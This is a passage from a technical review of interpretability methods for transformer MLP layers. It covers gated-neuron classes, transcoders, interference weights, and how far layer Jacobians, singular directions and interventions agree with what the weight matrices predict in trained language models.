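SwiGLU layers have no exact tensor of this kind, but their neurons still have fixed weights. Each neuron has a gate vector (its row of W_gate), an up vector (its row of W_up) and an output vector (its column of W_down). Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classify neurons by the angles between these vectors, counting a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5:

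| Up vector and output vector | Gate vector along the output vector | Gate vector not along the output vector |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposed | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

The sign of the cosine between gate and output doesn't matter, because flipping the signs of both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's function unchanged.

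The classes show what a neuron does to the directions it reads. Suppose a conditional enrichment neuron's up and output vectors are both v, and its gate vector is perpendicular to v. When the gate is open, the neuron adds a positive multiple of vvᵀ to the layer's Jacobian. The residual connection already passes v through with gain 1, so, leaving normalization aside, the neuron amplifies the stream's component along v. A conditional depletion neuron, whose output vector is −v, reduces that component. An SVD of W_up or W_down alone can't distinguish the two, because neither matrix contains both the neuron's input and output vectors.

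Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons wrote to a direction they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reached 50%. More than 80% of these neurons were of the conditional enrichment type. The overlap between read and write directions is far above chance, because two random vectors at that model's width of 3,072 typically have a cosine of about 0.02. In all 12 models, the median cosine between up and output vectors was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last few.

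The boundaries between classes are somewhat arbitrary. Few neurons had cosines near 1 or −1, and those labelled "orthogonal output" often belonged to groups that leaned towards enrichment or depletion, rather than clustering around zero. Gerstner and Schütze think enrichment neurons add related concepts, as when a model retrieves facts about a named subject, but they had not yet tested this by removing neurons.

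In most neurons the gate and up vectors were nearly perpendicular, yet in several case studies both responded to the same concept. Two perpendicular vectors can both partly align with a third, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Requiring an input to have a positive dot product with both vectors selects a quarter of the plane instead of half, so the neuron detects the concept more precisely.

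A neuron's class doesn't always predict its effect either. One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B usually suppresses the token "again". But when "again" is already a plausible next word, the neuron's gate value is slightly below zero, where SiLU is negative. This reverses the sign of the neuron's output, so the neuron promotes "again". An analyst who treated SiLU as an on-off switch would miss this.

This method scales easily because it needs only three cosines per neuron, but it gives thousands of labels per layer and no short list of leading directions. Examining neurons one at a time also misses their combined effects. A hundred neurons that each contribute 0.01 between the same pair of directions have the same effect as one that contributes 1, and two strong neurons can cancel.

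### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a wider one that has few active neurons on any input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec, with z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

and train it to minimize

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z(x)).

The first term makes the transcoder imitate the layer, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Each hidden unit, or feature, has a fixed encoder vector that determines when it is active and a fixed decoder vector that it writes to the output. The transcoder's Jacobian has the same form as any ReLU layer's, but at each input it is a sum of only a few rank-one matrices, each of which ideally has one recognizable meaning.

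If one feature precedes another in the network, its direct contribution to the later feature's pre-activation is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector).

Only the first factor, the earlier feature's activation, depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.5, the earlier feature contributes 2 when its activation is 4 and nothing when it is inactive. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it can be computed once for all texts. Replacing the decoder vector with a token's embedding gives that token's direct effect on a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were endings of mainly Polish surnames, such as "owsky" and "kowski".

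Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder raised the model's loss no more than replacing the layer's output with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, although they tuned the autoencoders less thoroughly. In a blind comparison, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an autoencoder. They also inferred, from the connections and activations of earlier features, that one feature responds to semicolons between citations in parentheses. They did this without seeing any text that activates the feature, and then confirmed it from the texts.

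They also studied how GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A handful of transcoder features in one layer recovered most of the model's performance, while many more neurons were needed to match those features. Even the full transcoder did not recover all of the model's performance. *Circuit Insights* extends the reading of weights with WeightLens, a method that describes transcoder features without a dataset. WeightLens matches or exceeds existing methods on features that don't depend on context, which fixed connections should describe best.

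### Interference weights

A large fixed connection between two features may have no function. Suppose a model stores three features in a two-dimensional stream, along unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Each feature has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, so the weights connect every pair even if the features are unrelated. When only one feature is active, a ReLU removes the two negative values, which is one reason a network can tolerate them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. In their more realistic toy models, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights did not separate the two kinds. They call these results preliminary and ask readers to hold them with low confidence.

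In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained transformer with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. In this model, the connections between tokens, transcoder features and output scores are therefore fixed products of matrices. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output score promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing this weight would improve the model's predictions. The path doesn't pass through the MLP layer, so the transcoder can't have created the problem.

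Turner and colleagues used 537 million tokens to estimate each connection's effectiveness, which measures how much the predicted probabilities would change without it. The large weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". It hardly matters because "utions" is never a plausible continuation where "IN" occurs, just as a large singular value is irrelevant if inputs never extend in its direction. Other large weights do matter. For a feature that detects Chinese text, the largest weights promoted the first bytes of Chinese characters and were helpful.

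Written out in full, the model has 331 million connections. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more. But even after this pruning, a one-layer model still has tens of millions of connections, and in a random sample of 7,765 connections, nearly half reduced the loss on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that better features would help more than a better way of filtering connections. Their filter also requires running the model on a large amount of text, so reading fixed connections does not remove the need for data.

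### When the replacement works differently

For each input, a transcoder also fails to reproduce part of the layer's output. Turner and colleagues add this error back so that their expanded model gives exactly the original predictions, but no connection in the model explains the error.

A transcoder with no error on its training data could still misrepresent how the layer computes its output. If two input directions always occur together in the data, a transcoder that reads only the first can exactly reproduce the output of a layer that reads only the second. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same result by different steps.

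The risk is greater for replacements that span several layers. *Circuit Tracing*, from the Transformer Circuits Thread, replaces the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests such transcoders on a small logical task with a known solution. Where the original network computes an intermediate result in one layer and uses it in another, the transcoder can replace the chain with several direct connections that give the same output. Pearce and colleagues also object that transcoders in general may be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs because they depend on a dataset. A full set of eigenvectors for a bilinear layer avoids this problem because it reproduces the layer's output on every input.

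## How far Jacobians depart from the weights in trained language models

If gates barely change a layer's leading directions, an analyst can read those directions from the weights without computing the Jacobian at each input. The most direct test would compute Jacobians at many inputs and measure the angles between their leading singular vectors and those of the weight matrices. In trained language models, researchers have instead measured the size of the Jacobian, the directions in which a layer writes, the similarity between Jacobians, and how well one linear map can approximate a layer.

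### The size of the MLP Jacobian

Jaca and colleagues computed the exact Jacobian of every MLP layer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 28 layers and a residual stream of 1,536 dimensions. At each token they recorded the largest singular value and the mean squared singular value, the average factor by which the layer multiplies the squared length of a small random change to its input. The largest singular value exceeded 1 in every layer and the mean squared value did so in all but the first few, and both rose towards the end of the network. Results for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini were qualitatively the same.

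Their estimate of the mean squared singular value is

F_down (F_gate · D + F_up · S),

where each F is the scaled sum of a weight matrix's squared entries, S is the mean square of the gate values SiLU(g), and D is the mean square of the entries of u ⊙ SiLU′(g). Jaca and colleagues show its close fit to the measured values only in a plot, without an error figure. They attribute its larger errors in the second and third layers to a few outlier tokens that inflate the measured average. Every token passes through the same weights, so such differences between tokens must come from the gates and signals. Jaca and colleagues call the formula a weight-only diagnostic, but it needs S and D as well, and an analyst can obtain those only by running the model on text.

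Such an average gain reveals little about direction. For a ReLU layer with W_in = diag(3, 1) and W_out = I, the plain-layer estimate is 2.5 when one neuron is active, whichever neuron it is. The true value is 4.5 if the first neuron is active and 0.5 if the second is. The estimate equals the average of these two values, but it doesn't indicate the leading direction, which is the first axis when the first neuron is active and the second axis when the second is.

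S and D also don't measure how many neurons are active. Gate values of 2 and 0 have the same mean square as two gate values of 1.41, but with 2 and 0, only one neuron contributes to the W_up term of the Jacobian.

Jaca and colleagues also added small disturbances to a token's vector and tracked them through complete blocks, including attention, normalization and the residual connection. The disturbances grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last layers, where the MLP Jacobians are largest. The size of one layer's Jacobian therefore doesn't predict how a disturbance changes across the whole network. In the middle layers, a disturbance's size was almost exactly proportional to its initial size (fitted exponent 0.993 ± 0.007), as the Jacobian predicts for disturbances this small.

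### The directions an output matrix writes

An MLP layer's output is always W_out times the neuron activations, which suggests that the left singular vectors of W_out are reliable directions for interpreting the weights. Manvi and Tajreen tested this in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, using Gemma-2-2B and 16,384 tokens of encyclopedia text. For each candidate output direction, they calculated what they call the energy lift, which is the share of the output's squared length along that direction, averaged over tokens, minus the share along a random direction.

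The left singular vectors of the whole output matrix were compared with those of "tiles", which are blocks of adjacent columns that each get their own SVD. The same number of directions was used for both. The table gives the average lift for the output matrices of the MLP and attention layers.

| Layer | MLP, whole matrix | MLP, tiles | Attention, whole matrix | Attention, tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
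| 0 | 0.012 | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.192 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.107 | 0.097 | 0.346 |
| 12 | 0.015 | 0.122 | 0.090 | 0.202 |
| 18 | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.102 | 0.383 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.146 |

At layer 12, a singular vector of the whole MLP output matrix captured about 1.5% of the output on average, compared with about 12% for a singular vector of a tile. The final MLP layer showed no difference.

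Even when a matrix acts linearly, its leading singular vectors can be a poor guide to its typical outputs if its inputs are uneven. Here, the gates determine which activation patterns reach the output matrix. Suppose one neuron writes along the first axis with gain 3 and another writes along the second axis with gain 1. If their typical activations are 0.1 and 2, the output is (0.3, 2), and 98% of its squared length lies along the second axis. The output matrix's leading left singular vector lies along the first axis and captures only 2%.

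But the lift figures understate how much of the output the whole-matrix SVD captures. With the default settings, the MLP output matrix has 18 tiles and two directions per tile, so the comparison uses 36 tile directions and 36 singular vectors of the whole matrix. The singular vectors are perpendicular, so their shares of the output's squared length can add up to at most 1, and their average can't exceed 1/36, or about 0.028. Their average lift of 0.015 means that together they capture roughly 55% of the squared length, whereas 36 random directions would capture 1.6%. The averages don't show how evenly the singular vectors divide this 55%. Directions from different tiles can overlap, so finding the same strong direction in several tiles raises the tile average without capturing more of the output. The tile average of 0.122 is possible only if many of the tile directions nearly coincide.

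Another measurement suggests overlap. Manvi and Tajreen reconstructed each token's output from the eight most active tile directions. At layer 12, the share of the output these directions explained exceeded that of a random set by 0.48 when each tile supplied one direction, and by 0.49 when each supplied sixteen. They did not report the same test for the whole-matrix singular vectors, so it is unclear which set describes the output better as a group.

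Tiles of an MLP matrix also depend on the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. Reordering the neurons changes the contents of every tile, but not the layer's function or the left singular vectors of the whole matrix. In an attention output matrix, adjacent columns belong to the same head, so blocks of columns have a more natural meaning.

### Multiplying the up-projection by mean gate values

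The clearest sign in this work that gates matter comes from W_up, the matrix that carries the signal in a SwiGLU-type layer. (Gemma's gates use GELU instead of SiLU, but the structure is the same.) The raw matrix failed Manvi and Tajreen's tests, but "effective" versions of it passed in every layer. The default version is diag(ḡ)W_up, where ḡ holds each neuron's average gate value over the text. This product is the averaged detached Jacobian from the layer's input to its gated neurons, so the correction is a simple case of averaging over inputs.

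Mean gate values can reverse the ranking of directions, as in the earlier example of an averaged Jacobian. Manvi and Tajreen also had to correct the value matrix in the attention layers, W_V. They replaced it with a linear map fitted from the layer's input to the values after attention had mixed them across positions.

The tests for the corrected matrices were easier, however. The required margin over random directions was 0.002 instead of 0.005, and the minimum score for reconstructing the output was 0.08 instead of 0.15. If the mean-gate version failed, the software tried other versions, and it kept the best passing trial for each matrix. Manvi and Tajreen, who both work at Aquin Labs, designed the tests and set the pass marks. Their main result, that all 182 matrices passed, is therefore weak evidence. The failure of the raw W_up is more informative, although they don't report its scores.

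### Jacobians that share leading directions

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, compared Jacobians with one another in more than 30 language models. They used whole blocks, with attention, MLP and normalization but without the block's residual connection. To compare Jacobians J and J′, they took the top K left and right singular vectors of J′, as the columns of U′ and V′, and computed

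A = U′ᵀ J V′.

If J has the same leading singular vectors in the same order, A is diagonal and contains J's largest singular values. If the two sets of vectors are unrelated, the entries of A are small.

In trained models, A was close to diagonal both for the same block at different tokens and for different blocks at the same token. Randomly initialized models showed neither pattern. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, the alignment between blocks grew throughout training and became strongest between neighbouring blocks. Jacobians that describe how one token affects another were also aligned, but the strength of the alignment varied from pair to pair.

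Gates differ between tokens, so the alignment between tokens suggests that many of a block's leading directions stay the same when the gates change. This supports using a fixed matrix, but not necessarily a weight matrix. For example, if the first neuron in the layer with W_in = diag(3, 1) were inactive at every token of a text, all the Jacobians would have the second axis as their leading direction, while the leading singular direction of W_in is the first axis.

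The alignment between blocks is more surprising, because each block has its own weights. When blocks share a direction, the residual connection compounds its gain. Aubry and colleagues show that in a simplified version, where all blocks have the same singular directions and each block's input and output directions match, a direction with singular value s grows by a factor of (1 + s)ᴸ over L blocks. For L = 30, the factor is 237 when s = 0.2 and 17 when s = 0.1. Modest differences within each block therefore become large across the network, which may help explain why the detached Jacobians that Golden computed for whole models have stable ranks so close to 1.

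The coupling score can be high even without alignment. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the size of A − S to the sum of J's top K singular values, where S is the diagonal matrix of those values. If J has K equal singular values and A is zero, meaning no alignment, the score is 1 − 1/√K, which is 0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 400. The contrast with untrained models and the visible diagonals are therefore better evidence of alignment than a high score. Aubry and colleagues also report that average coupling explains 80% of the variance in benchmark results across models, more than parameter count, depth or width does. However, they set K to a tenth of the model's width for that comparison, which can raise the scores of wider models even if their Jacobians are no better aligned.

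In Ostrow and colleagues' plots for four language models, the mean Jacobian differed greatly from the individual Jacobians, which seems to suggest instead that the leading directions vary between inputs. But these Jacobians cross about half the network and end at the next token's position, while Aubry and colleagues found the strongest alignment between tokens within single blocks and at a single position. The leading directions could therefore be similar between tokens over one block and still vary over many.

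### Near-linear blocks and the residual connection

If a transformer block were exactly linear, its Jacobian would be the same at every input. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, present evidence that blocks come close to this. They collected the residual stream vectors before and after each block, subtracted the averages, and scaled both sets to a total squared length of 1. With these sets as the rows of X and Y, their linearity score is

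1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²,

the share of the variance in the later vectors that the best linear map explains. The scores were close to 1 in every decoder model they tested, including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models, and they cite a typical value of 0.99.

The residual connection can produce such a score even if the block's update is not linear at all. Suppose a block adds an update that is a tenth as long as its input and uncorrelated with it. A linear map that copies the input leaves an error of 0.01/1.01 of the output's variance, so the score is already 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that blocks add relatively short updates, and that the score fell significantly when they subtracted each block's input from its output. They plot this fall but give no figures in the text. Consistent with short updates, *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) reports that the features of adjacent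 layers have a high cosine similarity for most samples.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the linearity score with the residual connection included fell during pretraining, while fine-tuning on specific tasks raised the score without it by between 0.004 and 0.38, depending on the model and task. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the errors of the linear fit had a long tail, so those layers acted much less linearly on a few tokens than on the rest. The researchers could remove the most linear blocks, or replace them with linear maps, without much loss of performance. This is useful for compression, but a block that can be removed with little loss may simply contribute little.

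A follow-up on models that process both images and text, Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, reports near-linear behaviour even without the residual connection. The two models, LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, both build on Mistral-7B. But the printed formula for the residual-free score does not remove the residual connection. It minimizes

‖XA − (Y − X)‖² = ‖X(A + I) − Y‖².

Since A can be any matrix, A + I can be too, so the minimum is the same as in the ordinary score. Subtracting X would change the result only if the updates Y − X were then rescaled to a total squared length of 1, so that the error is a share of the updates' own variance.

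Mussabayev and Mussabayev also used too few text tokens to test linearity. They analysed 16 questions, with 1,563 text tokens whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions. When there are fewer vectors than dimensions, a linear map can generally fit any set of outputs exactly, so random outputs would also score about 1. Their results therefore add little evidence that a block's own contribution is linear.

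Aubry and colleagues use "linearity" to mean the straightness of a token's path through the layers. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly straight path, trained models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. Straightness does not show whether the blocks themselves are linear, because highly nonlinear blocks can produce a straight path and linear maps can produce a curved one.

### Linear fits to the MLP layer alone

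Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, avoids the residual problem by fitting a linear map plus a constant from each MLP layer's input to its output. The score is the share of the output's variance that the fit explains on held-out tokens. Whipp reports results for three small models, each with 12 blocks and a width of 768. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, and llama-160m uses SwiGLU.

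| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A layer with the same Jacobian everywhere would score 1. A single ReLU neuron with a standard normal input scores 0.73, although its derivative is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Many of the layers in the table score lower, so their Jacobians must vary considerably with the input. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and activation function but very different profiles, so Whipp concludes that training rather than architecture determines how linear a layer is. The profiles barely changed when he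 replaced encyclopedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99).

Some of the high scores depend on a few output coordinates with unusually large variance. GPT-2's block 2 scores 0.996, but a rank-one map reaches at least 90% of that score, and the median output coordinate scores only 0.16. Pythia's block 0 has a lower overall score, 0.92, but its median coordinate scores 0.89, and a map must have rank 376 to reach 90% of the overall score. The high-variance coordinates also dominate the singular values of the fitted matrix, so Whipp estimated the number of important directions from how well low-rank maps predict the output rather than from the matrix's SVD.

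The part of an MLP layer that a linear map misses can strongly affect the model's predictions. In block 0 of llama-160m, where the linear fit has a score of 0.96, replacing the MLP layer with that fit raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 76 from a base of about 41. The same replacement in block 1 of GPT-2, where the score is 0.95, raised perplexity by only about 1 from a base of 64. Adding 16 product terms to the linear fit improved the score by less than 0.01 in the median layer and by 0.13 at most. A handful of pairwise products therefore does not account for what the linear map misses, even in the SwiGLU model, whose neurons multiply two signals.

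Whipp also examined two layers of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter SwiGLU model, and found scores of 0.04 to 0.07. For the median output coordinate, the linear fit predicted held-out values worse than a constant. He treats these results as only a rough indication. The fit has many more parameters at TinyLlama's width of 2,048, which may lower its held-out score. Whipp is an independent researcher working alone, and his full survey covers only models of up to about 160 million parameters. Even so, his results make it unlikely that the near-perfect linearity of whole blocks carries over to their MLP layers.

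### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures, for each input, the angles between the leading singular subspaces of the weights and those of the Jacobian. Jaca and colleagues' method already produces exact MLP Jacobians for individual tokens, so what remains is to compute the SVD of each one and compare it with the SVD of the folded weights. Comparing subspaces, preferably cut off at a clear gap in the singular values, would avoid mistaking the instability of individual singular vectors for an effect of the gates.

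For a plain MLP layer, the natural fixed matrix to compare with the Jacobian is the product W_out W_in. A SwiGLU layer has no single counterpart, because both W_up and W_gate multiply the input. Researchers could compare the Jacobian with W_down diag(ḡ) W_up, where ḡ holds the average gate values, as well as with W_up and W_gate, to see how much including the average gates reduces any disagreement.

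The comparison would also need a stricter baseline than random subspaces. Two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 1,536-dimensional stream have an average squared cosine of about 0.007, and almost any result would exceed this because the Jacobian contains the weights as factors. One option would be to shuffle the gate values and slopes among the neurons at each token and recompute the Jacobian. If the real Jacobians were closer to the weights than the shuffled ones, training would have coordinated the gates with the leading weight directions. If they were further away, the gates would be shifting the layer's response towards directions with smaller singular values in the weights.

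## Whether singular directions predict the effect of an intervention

If a direction matters to a network, changing the network along it should change the output. Researchers make such changes by deleting terms from a weight matrix's SVD, swapping in the signal from another prompt, or adding a steering vector to the residual stream. The Jacobian correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, but these interventions are often large enough to switch gates.

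### Steps that switch a gate

At the input (−1, 2), the ReLU layer with W_in = diag(3, 1) and W_out = I has its first neuron off, so its Jacobian is diag(0, 1). This predicts that a step of any length along the first axis has no effect, which is correct up to length 1. A longer step switches the neuron on, and a step of length t then changes the output by 3(t − 1). A step of length t along the second axis changes the output by t. The second axis therefore has the larger effect up to t = 1.5, as the Jacobian predicts, and the first axis has the larger effect beyond that, as the weights predict.

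The weights predict this ranking correctly for long steps, but not the size of the effect. At t = 2 along the first axis, the output changes by 3, while the Jacobian predicts 0 and the weight gain predicts 6. For deletions, the weights predict the wrong ranking. Removing the input's first component moves x₁ from −1 to 0 and leaves the output unchanged, whereas removing the second component takes the output to zero.

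With SiLU, the derivative can predict the wrong sign for the change in output. At a pre-activation of −4 the slope is about −0.05, so the derivative predicts that raising the pre-activation to 2 will lower the output by 0.32, but the output rises by 1.83.

Researchers call this flatness "saturation", and it also occurs in the softmax that produces attention weights. Suppose a head gives one of two positions 99.75% of its attention. Lowering that position's score by 12 reduces its share to 0.25%, but the derivative predicts a fall of only 3 percentage points. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues identified saturated attention in 2024 as one of two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax with the changed scores and uses derivatives only for the later steps. This fixes the error from the softmax, but not errors from MLP gates.

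Integrated gradients, an older technique that researchers have since combined with attribution patching, also accounts for gates that switch on or off. It averages the derivative at several points between the original value and the changed one. As x₁ goes from −1 to 1 in the ReLU layer, the slope is 0 for the first half and 3 for the second. Multiplying the average slope, 1.5, by the step of 2 gives the correct change of 3. The method needs a proposed change to evaluate, so it can correct a prediction but does not rank directions as an SVD does.

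### Learned masks over weight directions

To test weight directions in GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues took the SVD of the query-key and value-output matrices of every attention head, and of W_in and W_out in every MLP layer, with the biases included. They gave each singular direction a mask value between 0 and 1. A direction carries its normal signal at 1, and at 0 it carries the signal from a "corrupted" prompt, a slightly changed version with a different correct answer. In query-key matrices, a mask value of 0 deletes the direction instead. They left the weights unchanged and trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones, with a penalty on the sum of the mask values.

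The three tasks were to name the person who receives an object, complete a year so that it is later than one already mentioned, and choose "he" or "she" to match a name. KL divergence measures how far the masked model's probabilities are from the original's, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Task | Directions masked out | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
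| Recipient | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | – | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

A small share of the directions preserves most of the behaviour on the recipient and pronoun tasks. The evidence is weaker for the year task, where the exact-match score is only 0.33. Some of these mismatches may still be correct answers, because many years are later than the one in the prompt.

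Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned masks gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping the largest singular values or a random selection. Some advantage is expected, since they trained the masks to reduce KL divergence. But the result shows that the size of a singular value poorly predicts a direction's importance for a particular task.

In the pronoun task, for example, one direction in a layer-11 head has a singular value of 22.07 and top tokens such as "herself" and "Her", but its mask value is almost zero. Its average input signal was 0.755 on "he" prompts and 0.774 on "she" prompts, so its output differs by only about 0.42 between them. A direction in layer 10 has a smaller singular value, 9.15, but its signal was −0.273 on "he" prompts and 0.652 on "she" prompts, so its output differs by about 8.5. Its mask value is 1.

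The layer-11 direction is active despite its near-zero mask. It writes an output of length 17 on both kinds of prompt, and swapping in the signal from a corrupted prompt hardly changes that output. Deleting the direction would remove it. The masks therefore identify the directions that distinguish a prompt from its corrupted version, which can differ from those with the largest effect when deleted.

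The penalty also favours dropping redundant directions. In the year task, one direction in a layer-9 head gave its highest attention score to the relevant year in 91% of prompts, but its mask value was close to zero. Several other directions in the same head had the same function.

The masked model runs with its normal activation functions, so the masking affects its gates. But the results combine attention heads and MLP layers, so they do not show how well the directions of W_in alone predict behaviour.

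### Swapping the pronoun signal

Ahmad and colleagues also intervened on the value-output directions related to gender. They replaced each direction's signal with its average on prompts of the other gender, multiplied the change by a factor from 1 to 20, and added it to the final residual stream vector. The table shows the score of the correct pronoun minus the score of the other pronoun.

| Factor | "He" prompts | "She" prompts |
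|---|---|---|
| No swap | 2.53 | 2.84 |
| 1 | −1.10 | 1.01 |
| 2 | −3.82 | −1.73 |
| 5 | −11.80 | −9.87 |
| 10 | −23.96 | −22.37 |
| 20 | −42.31 | −40.82 |

At a factor of 1, the swap changed 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she" on "he" prompts, but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he" on "she" prompts. Much of this asymmetry may come from a constant shift towards "she" that is separate from the swap. Between factors 1 and 2, both columns fall by about 2.7. Extrapolating linearly to a factor of 0 gives 1.62 and 3.75, which should match the scores without a swap but do not. A shift of 0.91 towards "she" would account for both discrepancies, but the paper does not mention one.

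Without the shift, a swap at natural strength would leave differences of about −0.2 and 0.1, roughly canceling the model's preference without reversing it. A change of 2.7 is about half of the total difference between the two kinds of prompt (2.53 + 2.84 = 5.37), which is still substantial evidence that the chosen directions matter.

At a factor of 20, the same lines predict scores of about −53 and −51, but the measured scores are about a fifth smaller in magnitude. This is because adding a long vector increases the scale by which the final LayerNorm divides.

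The weight directions predict the effect reasonably well here, even for changes 20 times their natural size. But the change enters after the last block, so no later gate can respond to it. When Millidge and Black deleted a single direction from a head in GPT-2 Medium, the effect did pass through later layers, but they tested the direction only at its natural strength.

### Damage from removing small singular values

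Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested whether larger singular values always matter more. They sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in all matrices of one type, and measured the increase in perplexity of Pythia-410M on a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth greatly increased perplexity for every matrix type. But in W_in and W_out, removing the smallest tenth increased perplexity more than removing groups from the middle of the spectrum.

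*Small Singular Values Matter* compares the spectrum of each weight matrix with the one that random matrix theory predicts for a matrix of independent random entries, to find which singular values training changed. Some MLP matrices had singular values both above and below the predicted range. The abstract of the conference version reports that zeroing the values that deviate from the prediction raises perplexity far more than zeroing values that fit it. A singular value's deviation from the random prediction can therefore be a better sign of its importance than its rank by size.

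Staats and colleagues also compared the right singular vectors with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of each layer's inputs. These eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the inputs have uncorrelated components. Singular vectors outside the random range often overlapped strongly with one of these eigenvectors. In one BERT matrix, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum, which is high for a space of 768 dimensions.

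Such an overlap can explain why a direction with a small singular value matters, because inputs may have large components along it. But the overlap measure counts a match with any eigenvector, including one along which the inputs hardly vary. The measure therefore shows that a weight direction reflects the structure of the data, but not how much that direction contributes.

Fine-tuning seemed to make the smallest singular values more important. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values and then fine-tuned it to answer yes/no questions, its accuracy stayed within the variation between five random seeds. When they fine-tuned first and then removed the smallest tenth, accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning stores information in the corresponding singular directions. It may also be that a model fine-tuned after the removal can adapt to it,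 though only to a limited extent, since fine-tuning did not repair the damage from removing the largest tenth.

These experiments remove a tenth of a matrix's directions in every block at once. They show which parts of a spectrum the model depends on, but not what any single direction does.

### Compression and the effect of gates

Model compression makes it easier to separate the effect of uneven inputs from that of gates. If W_k is a rank-k replacement for W, the mean squared error in the matrix's output is

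E‖(W − W_k)x‖² = ‖(W − W_k)C^½‖²,

where C is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs and the norm on the right is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Plain SVD truncation minimizes this error when C is a multiple of the identity. Activation-aware truncation instead truncates the SVD of WC^½ and then undoes the multiplication by C^½, which minimizes the error for any invertible C.

This formula doesn't include the activation function or its slopes, so the advantage of SVD-LLM over plain truncation on LLaMA-7B is evidence that the inputs extend further in some directions than in others, not that gates change which directions matter. For W_out the two effects mix, because its inputs are the neuron activations, whose distribution depends on the gates. But C averages over all inputs, so the method still chooses a single set of directions for the whole dataset.

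Activation-aware truncation can fail because it doesn't account for which neurons the gates turn off. Suppose the inputs to the layer with W_in = diag(3, 1) have x₁ between −2 and −1, and x₂ spread evenly between −2 and 2, independently of x₁. The first neuron is always off, so the layer outputs (0, x₂) when x₂ is positive and (0, 0) otherwise. With k = 1, both plain and activation-aware truncation keep the first axis, because it produces the larger pre-activations, and the truncated layer outputs zero for every input. Keeping only the second axis would preserve the output exactly.

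Some newer compression methods use gradients to estimate how deleting each component would change the model's loss. In this example the gradient through the first neuron is zero, so such a method would correctly delete the first axis. But the gradient is computed with the gates as they are before the deletion, so it doesn't account for neurons that the deletion switches on or off. If one component contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's pre-activation and another contributes −5, the neuron is off and the gradient through it is zero. Deleting the second component raises the pre-activation from −3 to 2 and switches the neuron on.

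### Steering with Jacobian singular vectors

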